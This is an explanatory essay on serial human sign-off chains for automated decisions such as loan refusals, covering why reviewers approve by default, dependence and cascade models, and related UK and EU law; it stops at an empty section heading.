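# Serial sign-off of automated decisions: how review chains perform and why reviewers approve by default

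## What a serial review chain is and what approving by default means

In a serial review chain, two or more people must each approve a case, one after another, before it takes effect. Hospitals use such chains for drug doses and banks use them for payments. Organisations also use them for automated decisions, which are decisions that software makes or recommends about a person, a payment or an action. The approvers typically come from compliance, which checks whether the organisation follows the rules that apply to it; risk, which monitors how much it could lose; and legal, which considers possible claims and complaints.

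A review chain has several reviewers so that a later one may catch what an earlier one missed, which only works if they examine the case. Reviewers can drift into approving by default, commonly called rubber-stamping, where they approve unless something forces a closer look. An approval then no longer shows that anyone examined the case.

### One refusal, three approvals

In an invented example, a woman applies online for a loan of £8,000. The lender's software reads her credit file, computes a score of 540 against a cut-off of 580, and recommends refusing the loan. The score is low because the file contains an unpaid debt that a previous tenant ran up at her address. So the recommendation is wrong, even though the software applied the lender's policy correctly to the data it had.

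The refusal goes to compliance first. The reviewer there sees the applicant's details, a reason code for adverse credit history and a checklist. He has to confirm that the software used no prohibited characteristic and that the applicant will get the notices the law requires. Both are in order, so he approves. The risk reviewer sees the score of 540, the cut-off of 580 and a green tick from compliance. She has to confirm that the refusal fits the credit policy. The score is below the cut-off, so she approves. The legal reviewer gets the draft refusal letter with two green ticks above it, and has to decide whether the letter would hold up if the applicant complained. It gives a reason and explains how to object, so the reviewer approves it too.

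The three reviewers didn't lie and weren't lazy, but none of them had the record of the debt open or asked whether the woman owed it. By approving, each reviewer asserted something like "I found nothing wrong with the part I was given". A manager who opens the log a year later will see three names under a refusal and naturally conclude that three people agreed the woman should not get the money.

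The lender has three chances to catch a mistake if three people check the same fact, but only one if each person checks a different fact. In this case, none of them checked who owned the debt. Compliance, risk and legal reviewers in a chain mostly divide the work, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people could have caught a particular error.

This failure also differs from approving by default, because the three reviewers did examine what they received. If the legal reviewer had seen two ticks and approved the letter without opening it, that would have been approving by default, but the log would look the same.

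### Approving a case, approving a system

The same departments may also approve the scoring system itself before launch. They are then making a much more general claim, that the model predicts default well enough across all applicants, that its inputs are lawful, and that the cut-off fits the losses the lender is willing to accept. One such approval covers every refusal that follows, but it does not show whether an individual applicant's file is correct.

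Cost pushes organisations towards approving a system as a whole rather than reviewing each decision. If a lender refuses 1,000 people a day and each reviewer spends five minutes on a case, each stage of the chain needs about 83 hours of work a day, or eleven full-time people. Reviewing a sample is the usual compromise. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that sampling is practical at high volume, but points out that the review comes after the fact, when the harm may already have happened, and that errors outside the sample may never surface.

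Reviewers of individual cases can work in series, where one person decides and the next confirms or challenges the decision, or in parallel, where two people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's verdict. Parallel review needs a rule for disagreements, such as letting either reviewer block the decision. The EDPS suggests serial review where there is time to deliberate, as in regulatory decisions, and parallel review for faster work such as air traffic control or medical diagnosis. That advice is open to question, because extra time does not hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, and the EDPS itself says parallel review reduces the bias that a first judgement introduces.

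The order of reviewers and what each can see of earlier reviews are separate choices. A second reviewer can come later and still make an independent check (also called a blind check), which means checking without seeing the earlier verdict or reasoning. The risk and legal reviewers in the loan case made primed checks, which means the earlier reviewer had already shared information that could influence them, in this case a green tick. Priming is one cause of dependence between reviewers, which is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next one's miss more likely.

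### Where the chains come from

Banks have long split the handling of a payment between a "maker", who enters it, and a "checker", who must release it before any money moves. This arrangement, also called the four-eyes principle, is largely meant to prevent fraud, since an employee who can't both enter and release a payment needs an accomplice to steal. The checker also catches slips, such as the maker typing £10,000 when the customer asked for £1,000, which are easy to spot by comparing the payment with the customer's request.

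A reviewer checking a credit refusal has no document that contains the right answer, so they have to form a judgement instead of comparing two numbers. The success of maker-checker in payments is therefore weak evidence that a second or third signature improves judgements about people.

The other precursor is the "three lines" model of risk management. The business units that take risks are responsible for managing them (first line), the risk and compliance functions set limits and challenge the business units (second line), and internal audit checks afterwards whether the other two are doing their jobs (third line). Official inquiries have criticised the model, but financial firms still usually use its terms to describe how they divide up control.

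A chain of compliance, risk and legal is closer to several second-line reviewers working in sequence after the business, which the three lines model does not call for. The three lines are not three approvers either. Internal audit, the third line, does not normally approve individual cases, because it would then be auditing its own decisions.

### What the law asks for

The central EU rule is *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reprints the exceptions, which include decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by EU or national law.

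The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule, after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority also found that the company had told drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions, as Biçer reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026). It is harder to determine how much those people must do than whether they are involved.

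The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and says it is not retroactive. Under the new Article 22A of the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

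The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human should

- review the decision at a point where the review can still change the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
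- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a person. By the same reasoning, a committee's approval of a system before launch would not make its later decisions human ones. The ICO also names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect, so the rules cover the £8,000 loan.

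By that list, this lender arguably has no meaningful human involvement, even though three loan reviewers gave their approval. The legal reviewer never saw the data behind the score. The risk reviewer saw the score but could only confirm that it was below the cut-off.

In the UK, the lender could also acknowledge that its decisions are made without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions are now broadly lawful there, with tighter limits where they rest on special categories of data, such as health. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If someone else's debt has been attributed to her, her objection may well be a better check than three approvals, since she is the one person who knows the debt is not hers.

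The guidance is not settled. The ICO had planned a final version for summer 2026, and a statutory code with more legal weight is not expected until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

None of these provisions sets a number of reviewers. The EU's AI Act does so in one place, Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and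 asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act's recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bases the rule on the seriousness of a wrong match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. "Separately" suggests an independent check, but the paragraph does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. Given the evidence about priming, that could matter a good deal.

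The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among these systems, and the National Law Review also lists credit assessment. From that date, a lender in the EU will need a scoring system that people can effectively oversee. Article 14 does not set a number of people, so a chain of three is the lender's own choice.

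### Humans who change nothing

Legal tests like the ICO's mostly describe the conditions of review (authority, training, data and timing). A reviewer could satisfy all of them and still catch no errors. The EDPS, which says it offers no legal interpretation, adds a test of results. It calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight "effective" when the human has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more accountable. To establish that a chain is effective by this definition, somebody has to find out what it stops, because inspecting its procedures is not enough.

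*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) calls the opposite condition "quasi-automation", which means including humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated decision system. One of Wagner's cases is police searches of air passengers, in which software scores passengers from their booking records and social media data, and officers decide whom to search. The officers may in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks they very rarely would, partly because each search also helps to calibrate the system. They are still personally liable for mistakes.

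Wagner worries that organisations have an incentive to add a human to automated decisions, however little that human does, because the rules on such decisions apply only when no human takes part. European data protection regulators saw the same loophole in 2017, and Wagner quotes their joint working party's statement that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture".

Wagner proposes seven signs for telling when a system is quasi-automated. Four are the reviewer's time, qualifications, support and access to information. Another is adaptation, meaning how far the reviewer must fit in with a system that should serve them. Liability is the least obvious sign. The more legal blame the reviewer carries, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to absorb it. The last is agency, meaning that reviewers should have the authority to change decisions and should regularly do so.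 This sign is less reliable than the others, because a low override rate can also mean that the software is rarely wrong.

Wagner's cases involve cars, borders and social media, and he judges each person by their relation to the machine. None of his seven signs concerns other reviewers. This leaves a gap for a chain of compliance, risk and legal reviewers, because a reviewer can have the time, the file and the authority and still approve because two colleagues already have.

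### Why reviewers approve by default

At least five causes can produce the same click.

Lack of time is the most visible reason reviewers approve by default. Wagner cites the EU border agency Frontex as saying that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which would be too little time to trace a disputed debt. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers repeated requests for approval, is closely related, but a tired reviewer may have plenty of time left and not use it.

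The loan's reviewers failed because they lacked information. An extra hour would not have helped them unless they could also have opened the record of the debt.

A reviewer may also see the error and be unable to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. The service's advisors had the formal power to override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also notes that reviewers may hold back because they fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

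Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. According to the EDPS, it grows when the system works on complex or specialised data that reviewers feel unqualified to question. Some of this trust is sensible. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it will also be right 98 times in 100, but will approve the two errors.

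Trust in earlier and later reviewers is the cause of default approval that is specific to chains. The legal team assumes that the risk team has checked the score. The compliance team, which reviews first, assumes that a later reviewer will catch anything serious. Psychologists distinguish diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others share that duty, from social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

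Approval by default has several causes, and they need different remedies. More time won't help an advisor whose manager forbids overrides, and better training on the software won't help a reviewer who is relying on a colleague. One way to tell the causes apart is to remove them one at a time. If the legal reviewer has an hour, the full credit file, real power to reject and good reason to doubt the software, but still approves after seeing two green ticks from colleagues, the cause is his reliance on their approval.

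### Catch rate, override rate and wrongful rejection

Suppose the lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 of those refusals are wrong. Suppose also that the review chain sends 25 refusals back and approves the other 975 refusals.

| | Refusal was wrong | Refusal was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain sent it back | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Chain approved it | 8 | 967 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

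The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the chain stops, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The override rate is the share of all decisions that reviewers change or reject, whether or not they were wrong, here 25 of 1,000, or 2.5%. A wrongful rejection occurs when reviewers reject the software's decision even though it was right. Reviewers wrongly reject 13 of the 980 correct refusals, or 1.3%.

If sending a case back reverses it, a chain that catches 60% of errors leaves the lender with 21 wrong outcomes, the 8 it missed plus the 13 it created, compared with 20 from the software alone. When errors are rare, even a low rate of sending back correct decisions can cancel the benefit of review. Whether this chain is worth having then depends on whether it is worse to turn away a good borrower or lend to a bad one.

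The override rate doesn't show how many wrong refusals a chain catches. Another chain could send back 25 refusals, only 2 of them wrong, and have the same override rate of 2.5% with a catch rate of 10%. The override rate is the figure organisations usually have, because anyone can count it from a log. To compute a catch rate, the lender has to know about the 8 wrong refusals that everyone approved, which means re-examining approved cases or planting errors. The woman with the previous tenant's debt is one of those 8, and in the log her case looks the same as the 967 correct refusals.

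## Models of what a chain catches and why reviewers stop checking

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong and 9,900 are sound. Three reviewers check the decisions in turn, and any of them can block a decision by rejecting it. Each reviewer catches 70% of the wrong decisions that reach them and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, and a real organisation would have to measure its own, but the example shows how much the result depends on whether the reviewers influence each other.

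### Three independent reviewers

If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that all three miss a wrong decision is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A chain therefore looks attractive, because only about 2.7 of the 100 wrong decisions pass, compared with 30 for a single reviewer.

The same multiplication applies to sound decisions. Each reviewer approves a sound decision with probability 0.95, and all three approve it with probability 0.857, so the chain blocks about 1,412 of the 9,900. The reviewers reject about 1,509 cases in total, and roughly 15 of every 16 rejections are mistakes.

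| Reviewer | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions caught | Sound decisions rejected | Sound decisions rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 70 | 495 | 7 |
| Second | 9,435 | 21 | 470 | 22 |
| Third | 8,944 | 6.3 | 447 | 71 |

The third reviewer is as skilled as the first but has far less to find, because only nine wrong decisions remain among 8,944 cases. At five minutes a case, she spends about 745 hours to catch six errors. When someone follows up one of her rejections, they will almost always find that the original decision was correct. The business unit will complain about the delay, and her manager may ask why she keeps stopping good cases. She can reduce the complaints by demanding stronger evidence before she rejects a decision.

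That is sensible up to a point. In a common model, each case has a suspicion score, and the reviewer rejects every case above a threshold. Scores for wrong and sound decisions follow two bell curves of equal spread, with a higher average for the wrong ones. If a reviewer with the rates above raises her threshold until she rejects only 1% of sound decisions, she will catch 44% of wrong ones. Three independent reviewers like her let 18 wrong decisions pass and block 294 sound ones. Many organisations would prefer this to the 2.7 and 1,412 with the original threshold.

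If the complaints continue until each reviewer wrongly rejects only 0.1% of sound decisions, each catches 18% of the wrong ones, and 55 of the 100 pass. The override rate is then below 1%, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign of good software.

Reviewers can also catch fewer wrong decisions because they make less effort. Three independent reviewers who each catch about 33% of wrong decisions do no better together than one who catches 70%, since 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3. A reviewer who catches 70% when careful would fall to 33% by properly examining about 47% of the cases, chosen at random, and approving the rest unread. Three such reviewers would also block about 685 sound decisions, against 495 for the single careful reviewer. Effort would have to fall by about half for this to happen, and laboratory experiments have measured how far it falls on shared tasks.

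### When one miss makes the next more likely

The usual formulas for dependence between reviewers come from nuclear safety. The 1980 draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann) defined five levels of dependence between one human error and the next, from zero to complete. The final handbook came out in 1983 (NUREG/CR-1278), and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the handbook's equations.

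Let N be the probability that a reviewer misses a wrong decision when working independently. If the previous reviewer has missed it, the probability that the next one also misses it becomes

- (1 + 19N)/20 under low dependence;
- (1 + 6N)/7 under moderate dependence;
- (1 + N)/2 under high dependence;
- 1 under complete dependence.

Yang and Park show that the expression a + (1 − a)N covers all of these, with a equal to 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. An intuitive reading is that the next reviewer repeats the earlier miss in a fraction a of cases and checks independently in the rest.

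With N = 0.3 and high dependence, the second reviewer has a 65% chance of repeating the first one's miss, and if that happens, the third has the same chance of missing it too. The chain then passes 12.7% of wrong decisions (0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65).

| Dependence | Chance that the next reviewer also misses | Wrong decisions that pass | Sound decisions that the chain blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 2.7 | 1,412 |
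| Low | 33.5% | 3.4 | 1,367 |
| Moderate | 40% | 4.8 | 1,284 |
| High | 65% | 12.7 | 959 |
| Complete | 100% | 30 | 495 |

The last column assumes that a colleague's approval of a sound decision pulls the next reviewer towards approval with the same weight. If so, a chain blocks fewer sound decisions as it drifts towards complete dependence. The people who handle complaints will see this improvement, but the extra errors that pass will go unnoticed.

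Two independent reviewers would let 9 wrong decisions through, compared with 12.7 for three highly dependent reviewers. An organisation with two reviewers may therefore gain more by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer than by hiring a third.

An analyst has to use judgement to choose a level of dependence for a real chain. Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual". They consider complete dependence unlikely too, though less rare. In their guidelines, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. Compliance, risk and legal reviewers have different training, which points to a lower level, but they often work from the same case summary on the same screen, which points to a higher one.

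Shared information can produce complete dependence even among careful people. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a firm that prepares tax returns from its customers' records. If a customer reports a false but believable expense, the error will end up in the return however well the staff check their calculations. The previous tenant's debt in the loan example is an error of this kind. Similarly, when Citibank sent lenders hundreds of millions of dollars by mistake in 2020, the three people who approved the payment had all misunderstood the same software settings.

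Even blind checks don't guarantee independence, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose every reviewer catches 95% of one half of the wrong decisions and 45% of the other half, without seeing a colleague's verdict. The average catch rate is still 70%, but three reviewers let through about 8.3 of every 100 wrong decisions, nearly all from the harder half, instead of the 2.7 expected if all errors were equally hard to spot. Multiplying average miss rates therefore overstates how many errors a chain catches whenever difficulty varies, as it almost certainly does in credit files and contracts.

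The formulas also simplify the influence of earlier reviewers by counting only the immediately preceding miss, so two earlier approvals sway the third reviewer no more than one would. Swain and Guttmann admit that this is "not entirely valid" but think their data are too uncertain to justify a more detailed model.

They also leave out negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely, because nuclear plants are usually cooperative. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, argue for considering the full range of dependence. For example, a legal team that distrusts compliance might well look harder at a case that compliance has approved. A newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published in 2021, is based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, which suits a review chain better than a fixed percentage.

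The percentages have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann said that much of their quantification rested on their own judgement and that analysts should use real data wherever they had any. According to Yang and Park, nobody has documented a technical basis for the 5%, 14.3% and 50% figures, which analysts have applied unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the values for low and moderate dependence. However, each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, which skews it towards high values. The same student also performed both actions, whereas a review chain depends on one person catching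 another's mistake. The equations are useful for comparing a chain under different assumptions, but a lender can't use them to determine what its own chain catches.

### Who can block a decision

In the example so far, any reviewer can block a case. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how such rules affect an organisation's errors. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and the organisation's structure determines how those errors combine.

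Sah and Stiglitz compare two extremes, hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, even if another has turned it down. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. A serial review chain is a hierarchy in this sense.

In Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the comparison extends to committees, where the organisation can choose how many members must agree. With independent reviewers and the rates used above, the rules give these results:

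| Rule | Wrong decisions that pass | Sound decisions that reviewers block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 495 |
| All three must approve (hierarchy) | 2.7 | 1,412 |
| Two of three must approve (committee) | 21.6 | 72 |
| Any one of three can approve (polyarchy) | 65.7 | 1 |

The committee passes fewer errors than the single reviewer and blocks fewer sound decisions. It passes more errors than the chain but blocks about a twentieth as many sound decisions. Moving from the committee to the chain stops 18.9 more wrong decisions and blocks 1,340 more sound ones, or 71 for each additional error stopped.

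The chain is therefore the better choice only if a missed error is more than 71 times as bad as a needless block. That could easily be true if a rejection only triggers a ten-minute second look, but it probably isn't if the rejection holds up someone's salary. The cost of the reviewers' time, which the 1988 paper also weighs, counts against having three people read every case.

Majority voting is a poor fit for some approvals, though. If the legal reviewer finds a decision unlawful, compliance and risk can't make it lawful by outvoting her. That is a reasonable argument for giving each function a veto, and it assumes that each judges a different question.

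Sah and Stiglitz also point out that an organisation's structure influences the errors its members make. The table leaves out this effect because it uses the same 70% and 5% for each reviewer under every rule. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues can block a case has less reason to be strict than one who decides alone, so the real gap between the chain and a single reviewer is probably narrower than the table shows.

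### Deferring to earlier approvals

A competent colleague's approval is evidence that a case is sound, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to take it into account. Suppose the third reviewer notices a warning sign that appears in 70% of wrong decisions and 5% of sound ones. How worried she should be depends on what she believes about the two earlier approvals.

If she thinks her colleagues approved the case without looking, their approvals give her no information and she is in the same position as a first reviewer. Of the 10,000 cases, the sign appears in 70 wrong ones and 495 sound ones, so the chance that this case is wrong is 70/565, or 12.4%. If she thinks both colleagues made real, independent checks, only 9 wrong decisions and about 8,935 sound ones should have reached her. The sign appears in 6.3 of the wrong decisions and 447 of the sound ones, so the chance that this case is wrong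 is about 1.4%.

Whether she should reject then depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to block a sound decision. Suppose it is 30 times as bad. If the chance of an error is 12.4%, she would block 7 sound decisions for every error she caught, so rejecting is worthwhile. If it is 1.4%, she would block 71, so she should approve despite the warning sign. If she would approve with or without the sign, she has no reason to open the file and look for it.

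At a cost ratio of 30, the second reviewer should still act on a warning sign, because he blocks only 22 sound decisions for each error he catches. At a ratio of 15 he should defer too, which leaves only one of the three signers checking.

Deferring is rational, not lazy, and it is the right policy if the earlier reviewers really checked. But a green tick looks the same if they approved without looking, and in that case her estimate of 1.4% is too low by a factor of nine and all 100 wrong decisions pass.

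Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) give the general theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information, because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behaviour at about the same time.

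In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. The first person follows their own signal. The second follows their own signal if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two both adopt, the third should adopt even with a bad signal. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their signal, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position.

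When each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the paper's formulas give a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two people, and a 19.5% chance that a wrong one has. Even a very long queue ends in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so adding a very large number of people improves accuracy by only about five percentage points. If they had pooled their signals, they would almost always have been right.

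One of the paper's examples is close to a review chain. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a manuscript should lean towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further still. Only rejections can cascade, because one acceptance ends the process. In a review chain, one rejection ends the process instead, so only approvals can cascade.

The model has some implications for how to run a chain:

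- **What reviewers pass on.** Cascades form because people see choices but not the evidence behind them. If each person's signal also became visible, contrary evidence would accumulate and could eventually change the outcome. A reviewer who approves a case but records a doubt about the address history gives the next reviewer something that a tick would not. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that behaviour generally converges on the correct action if people choose from a continuous range, so a confidence score may be better than a yes or no.
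- **Who goes first.** If the best-informed person decides first, everyone after them may simply follow. A better-informed person later in the sequence is more likely to trust their own information and break a cascade. This suggests putting the most expert reviewer last, although Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that such an order would arise by itself.
- **When verdicts become visible.** Hiding the first few choices until those people have all decided can give better results than showing each choice at once. In a three-person chain, that amounts to independent checks.

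Cascades are also fragile. Even a long one rests on the information of the first few people, so a small piece of public evidence can overturn it. A well-publicised error might make reviewers open files again, because they would learn that earlier approvals were less reliable than they had assumed. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity enforced by sanctions, which gets stronger as more people conform. A reviewer who approves because her manager punishes delay won't change her behaviour when she learns that earlier approvals were careless.

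The basic model fits sign-off imperfectly. It assumes that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, but in the worked example 99% of decisions are sound, so reviewers lean towards approval before any colleague has acted. The model also assumes that everyone knows how accurate everyone else is. Reviewers seldom find this out, and may overrate a colleague for years because missed errors go unnoticed.

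### The private costs of checking and rejecting

A reviewer may suspect a problem and still leave it to a colleague. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this kind of situation as a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts benefits less than those who don't. He linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described in 1968.

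Suppose each reviewer gains 10 points if somebody investigates a doubtful case, and whoever investigates loses 1 point. A sole reviewer will investigate, because 9 points are better than none. With several reviewers, each would prefer a colleague to do it. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, each investigates with a probability that makes investigating and waiting equally good.

Investigating is worth 9 points for certain. Waiting is worth 10 points times the chance that somebody else investigates. For the two choices to be worth the same, that chance must be 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that nobody else investigates. With two reviewers, each therefore waits 10% of the time, and both wait 1% of the time. With three, the other two must both wait 10% of the time, so each waits about 32% of the time (the square root of 0.1), and all three wait 3.2% of the time. For n reviewers,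 the chance that nobody investigates is (K/U)^(n/(n−1)), where U is the number of points each reviewer gains if anybody investigates and K is the number a reviewer loses by investigating.

Adding a reviewer therefore makes it more likely that nobody investigates. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) finds the same pattern even when only one of several volunteers has to do the work.

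The prediction that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer has not held up well. *Passing the Buck* (Bolle, 2011) cites experiments by Franzen and by Goeree and colleagues that contradict it. But people do seem to respond to whether their own action matters. Bolle also describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which participants contributed more often when the group could not succeed without them.

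The players in Diekmann's model act without knowing what the others have done, whereas reviewers in a chain act in order. Bolle models the sequential version, in which each player can fix a known problem at a cost or pass it on. If the cost is the same for everyone, a later player who still faces the problem is more likely to fix it than an earlier one, because fewer people remain who might fix it and the last player has nobody to pass it to.

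The last reviewer should be the most diligent under Bolle's model but the most likely to defer under the cascade model. The difference comes from what reviewers think an earlier approval means. Bolle's players know there is a problem that nobody has fixed. A legal reviewer who sees two earlier approvals usually takes them to mean there is no problem. If she knew that her colleagues hadn't checked the case, her position would be much closer to that of Bolle's last player, and she should check it herself.

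Objecting may also be harder for later reviewers. By the time a case reaches legal, someone may have drafted the letter or promised the customer an answer by Friday. In Bolle's examples where acting becomes more burdensome along the chain, later players are still more willing to act than earlier ones if the benefit is large compared with the burden, but less willing if it is small. A late reviewer is therefore most likely to let a doubt go in routine cases with modest stakes.

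A reviewer can be better off approving a decision that the organisation would want him to reject. In the earlier case, a missed error does the organisation 30 times as much harm as blocking a sound decision. The first reviewer should reject on a warning sign, because he blocks only 7 sound decisions for each error caught. But he alone is blamed for the delay, while all three reviewers share the blame for a missed error. A missed error therefore harms him 10 times as much as a block, which is still enough to favour rejecting. If only half of missed errors are ever discovered, that figure drops to 5, which is less than the 7 blocks needed to catch an error, so he is better off approving.

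His colleagues have even less reason to reject if they believe the earlier reviewers really checked. All three then approve everything, which is sensible for each of them but harms the organisation. Tracing missed errors back to individual reviewers would change these incentives, and so would removing the penalty for a reasonable rejection.

Reputation can add to the pressure to agree. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager copies the previous manager to look more able. If two colleagues have already approved a case, a reviewer who wrongly approves it shares the mistake with them, but she would be alone in wrongly rejecting it.

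### Specialists with different remits

Most of these models assume that reviewers are interchangeable and answer the same question. That assumption suits two nurses checking the same drug dose, but it is doubtful for compliance, risk and legal reviewers, who are supposed to look for different faults and may each add a check that the others can't make.

Suppose 100 wrong decisions are split equally among compliance, risk and legal faults, and each of three specialist reviewers catches 70% of the faults in their own field and none of the others. The chain then lets 30 wrong decisions pass, as many as a single reviewer who catches 70% of all faults. Removing the legal reviewer would raise that number to about 53, because nobody else catches legal faults. Three independent generalists who each catch 70% of all faults would let 2.7 pass, and removing one would raise that number only to 9. But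 specialists may know their field better than generalists do, and if each caught 90% of the faults in their own field, only 10 wrong decisions would pass.

Specialists also have little reason to defer to each other. In this example, a warning sign that appears in 70% of legal faults and 5% of all other cases means about a 4.5% chance of a legal fault, whether the two earlier reviewers checked carefully or approved without checking. The legal reviewer learns almost nothing about legal faults from a compliance check, so a cascade shouldn't start. It can still start if she assumes the compliance approval covers more than compliance checked.

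Clear remits should weaken the volunteer's dilemma too. Bolle shows that a player is more willing to act when she knows that only she can fix a problem than when others after her could also fix it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, likewise argue that groups of unlike people can avoid the dilemma. A plausible reason is that it is more obvious who should act when one person can do so most easily. If only the legal reviewer can assess a contract clause, she can't reasonably expect the risk reviewer to do it.

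The drawback of specialisation is that some faults fall outside every reviewer's field. Suppose 25 of the 100 wrong decisions come from incorrect input data, which no reviewer checks, and the other 75 are divided equally among the three fields. If each reviewer catches 70% of the faults in their own field, 47.5 wrong decisions pass. If all three caught every fault in their fields, 25 would still pass. A second legal reviewer wouldn't catch those 25, but one person who compared the data with its source could catch most of them.

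Real chains probably combine overlap and specialisation. All three reviewers might spot an absurd loan amount, while only one might know the deadline for sending a notice. The formulas for dependence are most relevant to the loan amount, since catching a missed deadline depends on how good that one reviewer is.

An organisation can look for such gaps without knowing any of the probabilities. It can list the ways a decision could be wrong and write beside each one which reviewer has both the evidence and the duty to notice it. In the loan example, "the debt belongs to someone else" would have no reviewer beside it.

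## Laboratory experiments on adding a second checker

A second reviewer adds nothing if sharing the work makes both reviewers careless enough. If two independent reviewers would each catch 70% of wrong decisions alone, but each catches roughly a third fewer when sharing the work, together they catch about as many as one reviewer working alone.

Experimenters can measure this loss because they plant the errors and know which ones each checker missed. Much of this research comes from psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, who had students look for faults in simulated factories and control rooms.

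### One checker after another

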